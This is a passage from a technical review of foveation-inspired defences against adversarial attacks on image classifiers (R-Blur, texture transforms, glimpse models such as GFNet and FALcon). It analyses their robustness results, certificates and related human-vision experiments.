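| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 35 / 18 / 2 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.008, R-Blur keeps 44% accuracy on ten classes of Ecoset but only 6% on all 565. With more classes, there are more wrong answers close to the right one, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the prediction. This probably also explains much of the warp's low accuracy on the full ImageNet, which was about 8% at 0.002 and almost zero at 0.004. On ten ImageNet classes, Vuyyuru and colleagues measured 43% for the warp at 0.005.

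Shah and colleagues tested L∞ budgets only up to 0.008, about half the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. *SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts’o and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival defence, includes that limit in a comparison under 25-step APGD. It reports accuracies for R-Blur of 18.0% at 1/255, 2.7% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255, compared with 49.6%, 42.4% and 30.8% for an adversarially trained network that is larger, with 50 layers. The paper does not state whether R-Blur was run again, and its first two R-Blur figures are nearly the same as the original ones. The zero at 4/255 is unsurprising, since accuracy was already down to about 2% at 0.008.

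### Checks for gradient masking

An attacker can compute gradients through R-Blur's blurring and mixing as usual, but noise that changed at every step could have misled the attack. Shah and colleagues prevented this by drawing one noise pattern and using it for all test images, which made the noise a known constant that an attacker could allow for. Any protection the noise gave must therefore have come from training with noise.

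Running APGD for 50 steps instead of 25 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and further steps hardly changed it. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks including one that doesn't use gradients, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 35% to 32% at a budget of 0.002 and from 18% to 16% at 0.004. These differences are small, so the robustness at these budgets is probably real.

Two other checks are less informative. The first averaged ten gradients at each step, as in expectation over transformation, and this made no difference. But if the noise and fixation points stayed frozen in this test too, all ten gradients would have been identical. The second kept R-Blur in the model but skipped it when calculating the gradient. This attack left the ImageNet model with 52% accuracy, compared with about 19% for the exact gradient, but as with the warp, an attack using such an approximation would probably be weak in any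 case.

The gap between 52% and 19% shows how much the attacker gains by taking the blur into account. Smooth perturbations survive the blur. At a standard deviation of 10.4 pixels, a wave that repeats every 56 pixels keeps half its strength, and one that repeats every 100 pixels keeps about 80%. The exact gradient leads the attack towards such smooth patterns, and towards the sharp squares around the fixation points.

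### Common corruptions

Shah and colleagues also tested the models on 17 types of common corruption at five levels of severity. The average accuracies, in per cent, were higher for R-Blur than for adversarial training.

| Model | ImageNet | Ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 33.6 | 39.4 |
| Random affine | 30.8 | 35.8 |
| Retinal warp | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| V1 front end | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| R-Blur | 39.0 | 45.6 |
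| Adversarial training | 34.2 | 38.5 |

R-Blur's advantage grows as the damage to the images becomes more severe. On ImageNet, it scores 52% at the mildest level, compared with 53% for the plain ResNet. At the most severe level, it scores 23%, compared with 13% for the plain ResNet and 18% for adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues conclude that R-Blur's robustness generalises better than that of adversarial training. Their choice of corruptions somewhat favours R-Blur. They left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both, but seven of the remaining 17 types are other kinds of noise or blur, such as speckle noise and the blur of an unfocused lens. They argue that tolerance to one kind of noise does not usually carry over to another, so noise training alone can't explain the result. R-Blur also had the highest median accuracy in most corruption categories at the severe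 levels, not only for noise.

Adversarial training barely helped on these corruptions, whereas it clearly helped on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images that Machiraju and colleagues used. How the two defences compare therefore depends on the dataset as well as the list of corruptions.

### Noise, blur and the number of fixations

Shah and colleagues removed parts of R-Blur one at a time to find out which ones matter. They also trained networks with simpler transforms that treat the whole image the same way. The table gives percentage accuracy on Ecoset-10 under APGD with an L∞ budget of 0.008.

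| Version | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89 | 44 |
| Five preset fixation points | 88 | 45 |
| No loss of colour | 89 | 43 |
| One central fixation point | 88 | 34 |
| No blur | 87 | 17 |
| No noise | 90 | 11 |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85 | 36 |
| Noise only | 91 | 30 |
| Uniform blur only | 88 | 5 |
| Uniform loss of colour only | 92 | 0 |

Removing the noise lowers accuracy by 33 points, removing the blur lowers it by 27, and using a single fixation point lowers it by 10. Greying the periphery, which is half of the biological idea, makes little difference. Predicting where a person would look does not help, since five preset points work just as well.

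Noise is also the most effective single component, with 30% accuracy by itself. Adding a uniform blur raises this to 36%, and replacing the uniform blur with the full R-Blur raises it to 44%. This last step adds several fixation points as well as foveation. With one central fixation point, R-Blur reaches only 34%, slightly less than the uniform blur with noise. In this experiment, foveation therefore improves robustness only when the network combines several differently blurred views. Even with one fixation point, however, it preserves more accuracy on unattacked images, at 88% compared with 85% for the uniform blur.

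Averaging several views without blur or noise is not enough either. The random affine network also averages five views, and its accuracy on Ecoset-10 falls to zero at this budget.

R-Blur without its blur is only 17% accurate, well below the 30% of a network with noise alone, even though it still has the noise, the loss of colour and the five fixation points. Shah and colleagues do not explain this unexpected result. They trained the two kinds of network with different settings, including learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4 on Ecoset-10, which may explain part of the gap. Because of these different settings, gaps of a few points between the full model's variants and the simpler transforms are also weak evidence.

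On the full ImageNet, noise alone accounts for even more of the gain at the smallest budget. The next table shows accuracies in per cent. The figures for the warp and the V1 front end come from subtracting the published differences from R-Blur's scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal warp | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform blur only | 7 | 1 | 0 |
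| V1 front end | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Noise only | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| R-Blur | 35 | 18 | 2 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.002, training with noise raises accuracy from 0 to 34%, and the rest of R-Blur adds 1 point. At 0.004, the rest of R-Blur adds 8 points. Noise training does at least as well as the V1 front end, which also contains noise.

R-Blur's largest lead over the retinal warp was 33 points, on Ecoset with an L2 budget of 0.5. But Shah and colleagues trained R-Blur with noise and the warp without it, so their results cannot show whether blurring the periphery works better than resampling it.

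Blur and noise may protect different parts of the image. R-Blur adds the noise first, and the blur then averages it over hundreds of neighbouring pixels. A blur with a standard deviation of 10.4 pixels reduces the noise from 0.125 to about 0.003, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The noise keeps its full strength in the sharp square around the fixation point, so the network learns to cope with noise mainly where the blur offers no protection. Removing either component therefore leaves part of the image unprotected. This would explain why the version without noise drops to 11% even though it keeps the blur. It would also explain why stronger noise improved robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy, an effect that Shah and colleagues also attribute to the blur.

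Increasing the blur strength β beyond 0.01 had no significant effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. At 0.01 the blur never exceeds 2.2 pixels in a 224-pixel image, so removing the finest detail seems to be enough. The steep decline in acuity towards the edge, which R-Blur copies from human acuity curves, apparently contributes little more.

The extra views also slow classification. A plain ResNet classifies 370 images a second, while R-Blur classifies 111 with five preset fixation points. The rate drops to 29 when the gaze-prediction network chooses the points, which doesn't improve robustness on Ecoset-10. R-Blur trains almost as fast as a plain ResNet, while adversarial training takes 1.8 times as long.

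### What the certificate covers

Because attacks can only set an upper limit on robustness, Shah and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a model's answer. It does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result.

The method turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each of them, and answers with the class that f chooses most often. If f chooses this class with a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

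R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.125 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.125 · 1.28, or 0.16. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with an R at least that large.

Nobody can know p exactly, so Shah and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a confidence of at least 99.9%. Even if f gives the same answer for every copy, they can guarantee only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. They round this limit to 4σ, which is about 0.5 for noise of 0.125 and about 1 for noise of 0.25.

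They computed certificates for 200 images from each dataset and compared R-Blur with a network trained on noisy images alone. Both were trained with noise of 0.125. When the certificate used the same noise, the network without blur had slightly higher certified accuracy. When the certificate used noise of 0.25, R-Blur was ahead by more than 10 points on ImageNet at a radius of about 1.

Shah and colleagues take the unmatched result as a sign that R-Blur's robustness generalises, while the other network overfits to its training noise. Blur averages out noise of any strength, so R-Blur could be expected to handle the stronger noise better. In practice, the defender chooses how much noise the certificate uses, so someone who wanted a radius of 1 could train the network on noise of 0.25. Shah and colleagues did not include such a network.

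They also certified a version of R-Blur trained without noise. It kept more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise, which they take as evidence that blur and loss of colour provide robustness by themselves. The same averaging at least partly explains this result, because a certificate depends on how reliably f recognises noisy images, and removing noise before classification improves that reliability.

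The guarantee applies only to g. The main experiments attacked R-Blur with a single noise pattern, and the certificate does not rule out a tiny perturbation that changes that model's answer. At σ = 0.125, if f correctly classifies 95% of the noisy copies of an image, g is certified up to a distance of 0.21, yet f may misclassify the image itself. Shah and colleagues note that certified accuracy at radii near 0.5 and 1 is close to the accuracy under APGD, and infer that the attack results are faithful. But the two accuracies are for different classifiers, so the certified accuracy cannot confirm the attack results.

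The certified distances are also small when converted to the L∞ norm, which most of the tests use. An L∞ perturbation of size ε can have an L2 norm of up to 388ε in a 224 by 224 colour image, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to 0.0013. This is below the smallest budget in the attack tests. The procedure is also too slow for everyday use, because a single certificate requires processing 100,000 copies of the image, which takes about 15 minutes at 111 images a second.

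## Peripheral texture, and what experiments on people show

R-Blur models peripheral vision as a loss of sharpness. Many vision scientists think instead that the periphery keeps much of the fine detail but loses its exact location. *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* points out that if acuity were the only limit, a reader could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. The greater limit is crowding, which makes a peripheral object hard to identify when other objects or clutter surround it.

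Blur and crowding discard different information, so they might protect a classifier from different perturbations. One group has built crowding-like processing into a network and attacked it. Other researchers have tested what people can see.

### Statistics instead of sharpness

*Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* sets out the statistical summary hypothesis, that the visual system summarises the image over regions that widen with distance from the fovea. The summary describes the texture in each region but not the position of every feature. Researchers often take the statistics from Portilla and Simoncelli's 2000 texture model, which measures the strength of patterns of different sizes and orientations, and how these measurements vary together.

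A much smaller set of statistics is enough to show how the summary differs from blur. Suppose a region is a row of eight pixels, and the summary contains only their mean, their standard deviation and the correlation between neighbours, counting the two end pixels as neighbours.

| Row of pixels | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |
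| 0.2 0.8 0.2 0.8 0.2 0.8 0.2 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 0.8 0.2 0.8 0.2 0.8 0.2 0.8 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

A blur that averages the whole region turns all four rows into the same grey. The statistics distinguish plain grey from stripes, and narrow stripes from wide ones. They do not distinguish the two rows of narrow stripes from each other, although every pixel differs by 0.6. Vision scientists use the term "metamers" for physically different images that look the same.

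*Opposing effects* reports that as pictures grew larger, people got better at telling two types of texture apart but worse at telling apart two samples of the same texture. This pattern fits the hypothesis, and a simple loss of sharpness would not obviously predict it. A larger sample gives a more reliable estimate of a texture's statistics, but it also makes the statistics of two samples of one texture more alike, so an observer who has only the statistics finds them harder to distinguish.

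*Beyond Bouma's window* describes an early test of the idea by Balas and colleagues, who used a single region because nobody could yet synthesise textures over several overlapping ones. An image synthesised from the statistics of a cluttered display resembles what people report under crowding, with features of neighbouring shapes merged or swapped.

Freeman and Simoncelli extended the method to whole scenes in 2011. They synthesised images that matched a scene's statistics in every region, and varied the size of the regions to find out when people stopped noticing a difference from the original. According to *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019), this happened when the region size was about half the eccentricity. This ratio is close to Bouma's law, a rule of thumb for how near another object must be to cause crowding. It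 also matches the receptive fields of V2, the area after V1, according to *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance*. Wallis and colleagues dispute the importance of the ratio and argue that the content of the scene matters more.

By the one-half rule, a region at an eccentricity of 10° is 5° wide. The smallest gap people can resolve there is about 0.12°, so the region is more than 40 times as wide.

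An attacker can change texture statistics with perturbations that blur would remove. In a region where half the pixels lie 0.1 above the mean and half 0.1 below it, the standard deviation is 0.1. A perturbation of ±4/255 that is unrelated to this pattern raises the standard deviation by only 1.2%. If the attacker instead brightens the light pixels and darkens the dark ones by 4/255, it rises by 16%. Averaging the region would remove both perturbations completely. Texture statistics do stop the attacker from using the exact position of a change within a region, but only an experiment can show how much protection that gives.

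### A texture transform inside a network

Synthesising one image to match a long list of statistics is slow, which makes the method awkward for training networks. Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein (2017), in *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer*, proposed a faster model that uses the internal features of a VGG network in place of hand-designed statistics. It relies on adaptive instance normalisation, a technique that Huang and Belongie developed for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. For one feature channel, the operation is

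AdaIN(u, v) = σ(v) · (u − μ(u)) / σ(u) + μ(v)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. If u comes from noise and v from a region of the image, the output has the region's mean and standard deviation but the layout of the noise. No iterative search is necessary, so a network can apply the operation as it runs.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) put a module of this kind into VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network. The module synthesises texture within regions that grow with eccentricity. It distorts the network's internal features rather than the input pixels, unlike a sampling transform. Gant and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights, on 20 classes of scenes from the Places dataset and 20 classes of objects from Ecoset, and attacked them with PGD at several stages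 of training.

The module significantly improved robustness for scenes, with the largest gain at the point in training when loss on held-out images was lowest. For objects, the improvement was not statistically significant. Gant and colleagues found no trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Their use of ten networks is a strength, since the warp experiments reported results for single networks without error bars.

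A plausible explanation for the difference between scenes and objects is that the module keeps texture and loses layout. A forest is still recognisable when patches of leaves and bark are in the wrong places, whereas recognising many objects depends on the arrangement of their parts. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect on objects is zero.

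As a control, Gant and colleagues also distorted the features in directions unrelated to texture. If an arbitrary distortion of the same size worked as well as texture, the benefit would have little to do with peripheral vision. This control is important because noise during training accounted for much of R-Blur's robustness, with or without a foveated design. If the module drew new noise each time it ran, a proper attack would also need expectation over transformation.

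*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* gives the only concrete robust accuracy for this module, citing Gant and colleagues for 40% under a five-step PGD attack at an L∞ budget of 0.005. It compares this with nearly 50% for R-Blur under 25 steps of APGD at 0.008. The comparison favours R-Blur more than it should, because R-Blur did that well only on datasets with ten classes, while Gant and colleagues used 20. The 40% is also reported without the accuracy of the same network minus the module, so it doesn't show how much the module added. Because the attack used only five steps, the 40% is best treated as an upper limit.

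In *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020), Deza and Konkle compared peripheral texture with blur more directly. They trained one set of networks on images with texture-like distortion in the periphery, another on images with foveated blur, and a third on uniformly blurred images. The texture networks were more accurate on new images of the same kind, more robust when part of the image was hidden, and more sensitive to fine detail. Deza and Konkle did not test the networks under attack and left adversarial robustness as an open question. Sensitivity to fine detail could well be a disadvantage under attack, because many adversarial perturbations consist of fine detail.

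### Images from a robust network in peripheral vision

Other evidence comes from networks that are already robust. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) asked whether adversarial training leads a network to discard the same information as human peripheral vision. Harrington and Deza could not inspect the human visual system's features, so they tested whether people confuse images that the network treats as equivalent.

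They used two 50-layer ResNets, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, both trained on nine broad ImageNet classes such as dogs, fish and insects. For each of about 900 photographs x, they started from an image of noise and adjusted it by gradient descent to find

x̃ = argmin over x₀ of ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖₂

where g gives the network's features just before its final layer. To the network, x̃ is nearly the same as x. The images synthesised from the ordinary network bear no resemblance to the photographs. Those from the robust network keep the rough structure of the object, with local distortions that look like texture.

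For comparison, Harrington and Deza made texforms, images synthesised from a texture model of peripheral vision. They set the model's region size and imaginary fixation point so that the texforms were about as distorted as the robust network's images. They showed the same images at every eccentricity, changing only their position on the screen.

Twelve students viewed the images, each 6.67° wide, while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. In an oddity task, they saw three images in the periphery one after another, for 100 milliseconds each, and picked the one that differed. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. In a matching task, they saw an image at the centre of gaze and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The oddity task always came first, so that nobody had looked directly at the images before judging them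 in peripheral vision.

The pattern was similar in both tasks.

| Source of the synthesised images | Original against synthesised image | Two synthesised images of the same photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Nearly perfect at every eccentricity | Near chance at every eccentricity |
| Robust network | Declines towards chance with eccentricity | Declines towards chance with eccentricity |
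| Texture model | Declines towards chance with eccentricity | Declines towards chance with eccentricity |

The curves for the robust network and the texture model nearly coincide, and individual participants showed the same trends. Harrington and Deza estimate that the robust network's images become indistinguishable from the originals slightly beyond 30°. Each participant completed 72 oddity trials per condition and eccentricity, or 864 across the group, which is enough to estimate a pooled result near chance to within about 3 percentage points.

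Part of the agreement comes from the design. The texforms were tuned to match the robust images on DISTS, a measure of image similarity that tolerates changes in texture, so the two sets should be about equally hard to tell from the originals at the centre of gaze. The rate at which performance declined with eccentricity is more informative, because the tuning did not fix it. But performance might decline at a similar rate for other, equally visible distortions. The ordinary network's images cannot rule this out, because they are so unlike the photographs that anyone could spot them at any eccentricity. Blurred or noisy images with the same DISTS score would have made a stricter comparison.

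Harrington and Deza addressed this concern by measuring the distortions at fine and coarse resolution. The robust images differed slightly more from the originals in pixel values than the texforms did, but had similar DISTS scores. Because DISTS was also used for tuning, the similar scores are not independent evidence. A more helpful test compared the networks, and the robust one classified texforms correctly almost twice as often as the ordinary one.

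The experiment therefore supports the idea that a robust network and peripheral vision discard similar information, but it does not show that foveation causes robustness. The network developed texture-like features after adversarial training, whereas a defence would need such features to produce robustness. Participants also never saw adversarially perturbed photographs or had to name objects. The robust network processes the whole image at uniform resolution, which suggests that any benefit comes from the texture-like features and not from their dependence on eccentricity.

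The match also doesn't explain why people resist perturbations they look at directly. At the centre of gaze, people easily distinguish the robust network's images from the originals. Even 10° away, at the corners of a picture about 14° wide, the two are far from indistinguishable.

Harrington and Deza offer a conjecture that would answer this objection. As people look around, they see the same object sometimes with the fovea and sometimes with the periphery, so they learn to recognise it from many distorted versions. Peripheral vision would then act as a regulariser during learning, and the benefit would extend to central vision. This is the feature-learning explanation with texture in place of blur. It has some indirect support from a finding by Ilyas and colleagues, cited by Harrington and Deza, that ordinary, non-adversarial training on images synthesised from a robust network produces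 a robust network.

The obvious test is to train a network on texforms and attack it, but Harrington and Deza explain that generating the texforms would have taken too long. The usual method takes about a day per image, and the accelerated one takes minutes. Even at one minute each, 100,000 images would take 69 days on a single machine. The module that Gant and colleagues used avoids this delay, and their mixed results are the closest thing to a direct test of the conjecture.

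### Adversarial images shown to people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images made to fool networks also fool people. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so they used a transfer attack. They optimised each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, which makes it more likely to work on a model it was not designed for.

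They also placed a retinal layer in front of each network to blur the image more strongly with eccentricity. They calculated the blur from measurements of the macaque visual system, the size of the screen and the viewer's distance from it. Defences use such a layer to protect the network, but here it helped the attacker. Gradients passed through the layer, so the optimisation did not use the budget on peripheral detail that the viewer could not resolve.

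Thirty-eight people looked at a cross, then saw an image 14.2° wide for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten frames of random black-and-white patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The L∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Viewers could notice the perturbation, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that someone with unlimited time would still see the same thing in the image.

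Noticeable perturbations could cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the perturbation flipped upside down, so that it kept almost the same statistics but no longer fitted the image. In another condition, with a perturbation budget of 40/255, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes the viewer could choose, for example an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". Viewers had to give a wrong answer, so the researchers could test whether the perturbation influenced which one they chose.

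Elsayed and colleagues found that the adversarial images influenced people's choices. Participants viewed the images with the retina's normal uneven sampling, so that sampling alone cannot make people immune. This is consistent with the results for foveated networks, whose protection weakened once the attacker computed gradients through the sampling transform.

The experiment does not show whether retinal sampling gives partial protection, because every participant had normal peripheral vision and the main conditions all used perturbations made with the retinal layer. A comparison with perturbations made without that layer would show how much an attacker gains by accounting for retinal sampling. People also withstood far larger perturbations than the foveated networks did. R-Blur failed almost completely on ImageNet at a sixteenth of the perturbation budget used on people, although it had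 to choose among 1,000 classes, which is much harder than the participants' choice between two.

Some of this gap may be due to the attack rather than the viewer. The retinal warp looked far more robust under a transfer attack than under a direct one, and people have only been tested with transfer attacks. Their apparent robustness is therefore an upper limit, just as a network's robust accuracy is.

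With unlimited viewing time, people can move their eyes to new fixation points, which a 63-millisecond glimpse does not allow. The brain also has time to use its many feedback connections. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately limited this feedback with the brief display and the patterns shown after it. The results cannot separate the effects of eye movements and feedback.

### Separating eccentricity, eye movements and time

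An experimenter could isolate the effect of eye movements by showing people adversarial images for one second under two conditions. In one, viewers would look around freely. In the other, an eye tracker would be used to move the image with their eyes, so that the same part stayed on the fovea. If changing the fixation point protects people, the perturbations should mislead them more often in the second condition. If people mainly need processing time, the two conditions should produce similar error rates, both lower than with a 63-millisecond display.

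Eccentricity needs a separate test with brief displays and a fixed gaze. The experimenter would show the same images at the centre and at, for example, 5° and 10°, recomputing the perturbation for each position through a matching retinal layer. Reusing one perturbation at every position would repeat the mistake of attacking a foveated model with perturbations made for an ordinary one. People also make more errors in the periphery on unperturbed images, so the test should measure how many more errors the perturbation causes than its flipped version.

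If the perturbations did less harm at 10° than at 5°, the experimenter could enlarge the images at 10° to occupy the same width of cortex. They would have to be about 1.9 times as wide, according to the magnification formula with Horton and Hoyt's values. If the reduction in harm then disappeared, the coarse scale of peripheral processing would be the likely cause. This test would not show whether blur or texture statistics explained the result, because pooling regions that grow in proportion to eccentricity would require almost the same enlargement, a factor of 2. The experimenter could distinguish the two by computing some perturbations through a blur layer in the attacker's model and others through a texture layer. If the texture-layer perturbations misled people in the periphery more often, texture statistics would be the better description of what reaches the viewer.

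These experiments would test what protects adults at the moment of viewing, but not whether years of seeing objects in the periphery had already shaped the features they use, because nobody can retrain a person's vision from the start with uniform sampling. The practical way to test this feature-learning explanation is still to compare networks that differ only in the peripheral images they were trained on.

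## Classifying from a sequence of glimpses

Most of the models so far use preset or random fixation points, or take them from a separate gaze-prediction network. The recurrent log-polar model instead computes each new fixation point from its earlier glimpses. Other researchers have built similar feedback loops using square crops or weighted views of the whole image.

These models keep far more accuracy than ordinary classifiers when the attacker creates the perturbation using another network. But when researchers attacked two crop-based models directly, the models lost almost all their accuracy. Weighted glimpses improved robustness to direct attacks in networks that were also adversarially trained.

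### How a model chooses where to look

At step t, the model takes a glimpse g of the image x at the fixation point lₜ and uses it to update its memory h. A policy π, which is a rule for choosing locations, then picks the next fixation point:

hₜ = f( hₜ₋₁, g(x, lₜ) )

lₜ₊₁ = π(hₜ)

After the last glimpse, the model either classifies the image from its memory or averages the class scores from all the glimpses.

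The simplest policy is to look at the same grid of points in every image. The five test points of the retinal warp are a small example.

A second kind of policy learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trace this approach to a 2014 model called RAM (recurrent models of visual attention). During training, the model draws its fixation points at random from the probabilities that the policy assigns to them. A common method, REINFORCE, then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

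(r − b) · ∇ log π(l₁, …, l_T)

where r is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the model's average accuracy. If that average is 70%, a sequence of fixation points that led to a correct answer gets a weight of +0.3 and becomes more likely. A sequence that led to a wrong answer gets −0.7 and becomes less likely.

Grids and reinforcement-trained policies usually use hard attention, in which the classifier receives only the selected pixels. The third kind, soft attention, gives every location a weight and takes the weighted sum of their features. It needs no trial and error because ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights.

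Hard attention complicates white-box attacks. If a policy scores two locations 2.0 and 1.9, the model crops the image at the first. A pixel change that raises the second score to 1.91 does not move the crop, so the gradient through this choice is zero, even though raising the score by slightly more than 0.1 would move the crop and could change the answer. Soft attention would weight the two locations 52.5% and 47.5%. Raising the second score to 1.91 would increase its weight by 0.25 percentage points, and the attacker's gradient would include that effect.

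Cropping blocks only part of the gradient, however. The loss L depends on the pixels directly and also through the fixation point l:

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂l) · (∂l/∂x)

The first term is the effect of changing pixels inside the current crops. The attacker can still compute it, because the network that classifies the crops is an ordinary one. The second term is the effect of moving the crops, which a hard choice sets to zero. An attack that uses only the first term can follow the crops by rerunning the policy after every step, whereas attacks aimed at the policy try to move them.

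### GFNet and FALcon under transferred attacks

Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two existing glimpse models without adversarial training. They describe the models' crops as foveation with an extreme cut-off, since each glimpse shows nothing outside its crop.

GFNet, the Glance and Focus Network, first shrinks the whole image to 96 by 96 pixels. A patch-proposal network uses this overview to choose a fixation point, where GFNet takes a crop of the same size at full resolution. GFNet takes three such crops in sequence, and a recurrent network combines the information from all four glimpses. The patch-proposal network learns by reinforcement, and its reward is larger when a new glimpse raises the probability of the correct label by more. GFNet normally stops once its prediction is confident enough, but Mukherjee and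 colleagues made it take all four glimpses.

FALcon was originally designed to locate objects. It starts from a fixed grid of points and runs a localizer network on a small glimpse at each one. If the network detects no part of an object, FALcon moves on to the next point. Otherwise it widens the glimpse in up to four directions until the object fits inside. It then passes only the resulting box with the highest confidence to a ResNet-50 for classification.

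Mukherjee and colleagues computed perturbations on ordinary networks, called surrogates, and applied them to the glimpse models. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the usual limit, with ten steps of 2/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD attacks computed on three surrogates, and under a variance-tuned attack, which transfers better between networks, computed on one.

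| Network | No attack | PGD from ResNet-50 | PGD from ResNet-34 | PGD from DenseNet-121 | Variance-tuned attack from ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 11.6 |
| FALcon | 73.0 | 31.7 | 49.8 | 43.2 | 29.4 |
| GFNet | 75.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 41.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The plain ResNet-50 scores 0% in the second results column because it was the surrogate, so it faced a white-box attack while the other networks faced a transfer attack. The ResNet-34 column gives a fairer comparison, in which GFNet beats the plain network by 26 points and FALcon beats it by 18. The paper's main results table lists 37.5% for FALcon with the ResNet-50 surrogate, but an appendix table shows that this figure comes from a more lenient scoring method.

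FALcon's classifier appears to be the same pretrained ResNet-50 that served as the surrogate. If so, the attacker had the right network but used a different view of the image from the one it classified, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments with object crops. Accuracy recovered from 0% to 31.7%, a smaller recovery than in those experiments.

GFNet is more accurate than the adversarially trained network under PGD, but mainly because its accuracy before the attack is much higher. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, PGD lowers GFNet's accuracy by 24 points and the adversarially trained network's by 0.2 points. Under the variance-tuned attack, GFNet is less accurate than the adversarially trained network whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

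The glimpse models' advantage also depends on the type of surrogate. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, Mukherjee and colleagues computed the perturbations on three vision transformers, which have a different design from ResNets. GFNet then led the plain ResNet-50 by only 3 to 9 points. FALcon ranged from 2 points ahead to 11 points behind, and was also 8 points less accurate on the clean images.

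None of these attacks used gradients from GFNet or FALcon. Mukherjee and colleagues say they wanted to measure inherent robustness, meaning the robustness of a method that nobody has adapted for defence, and they hope their findings will lead to specialised white-box attacks. However, a white-box attack on the unmodified models would also have measured inherent robustness, and more strictly. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2025) published a journal version under the same title, which again uses transfer attacks. It reports an accuracy gain of 2 to 21%, whereas the 2024 version describes the models as two to three times as robust as ordinary networks.

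### How much comes from shrinking the image

Low resolution is the first of two reasons Mukherjee and colleagues give for the robustness they observed. Shrinking an image from 224 to 96 pixels wide combines about 5.4 original pixels into each new one, which can cancel much of a fine perturbation.

They tested this by also shrinking the input of the plain ResNet-50. In one condition, they attacked the full-size image and then shrank it. In another, they shrank the image first and computed the perturbation at the smaller size. These are the accuracies in per cent for PGD with the ResNet-34 surrogate, using versions of GFNet trained for each size.

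| Attack | ResNet-50, 96 pixels | GFNet, 96 pixels | ResNet-50, 128 pixels | GFNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 | 76.7 |
| Full-size image, shrunk afterwards | 46.0 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| Image shrunk first | 13.2 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 36.2 |

Shrinking the attacked image to 128 pixels raises the plain network's accuracy from 31.5% to 54.1%, within 1.4 points of GFNet. The plain network was trained only on images 224 pixels wide, so retraining it at the smaller size might well close the gap. The effect is even larger with the ResNet-50 surrogate, where the plain network goes from 0% to 51.4%, while GFNet scores 46.0% at the same size. Most of GFNet's apparent robustness at 128 pixels can therefore be achieved without choosing fixation points.

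At 96 pixels GFNet still leads by 12 points, but the plain network is already 24 points behind on clean images at this size. Low resolution also can't fully explain GFNet's behaviour, since GFNet shrinks only its first glimpse and takes the other three as full-resolution crops, which preserve all the perturbation's detail. The perturbation may still do less harm in those crops because GFNet's networks were trained on different views from the surrogate's. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare GFNet's chosen fixation points with random ones, which would have shown whether the policy adds any robustness.

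Computing the perturbation at the smaller size lowers GFNet's accuracy by another 19 to 23 points, although the attacker still knows nothing about GFNet except its input size. Some of this drop may come from lost detail, if GFNet had to take its close-up crops from the shrunken image. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the same change lowers GFNet's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.0% at 96 pixels. An attacker with access to GFNet's own gradients would probably lower it further.

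### Fixations that escape the perturbation

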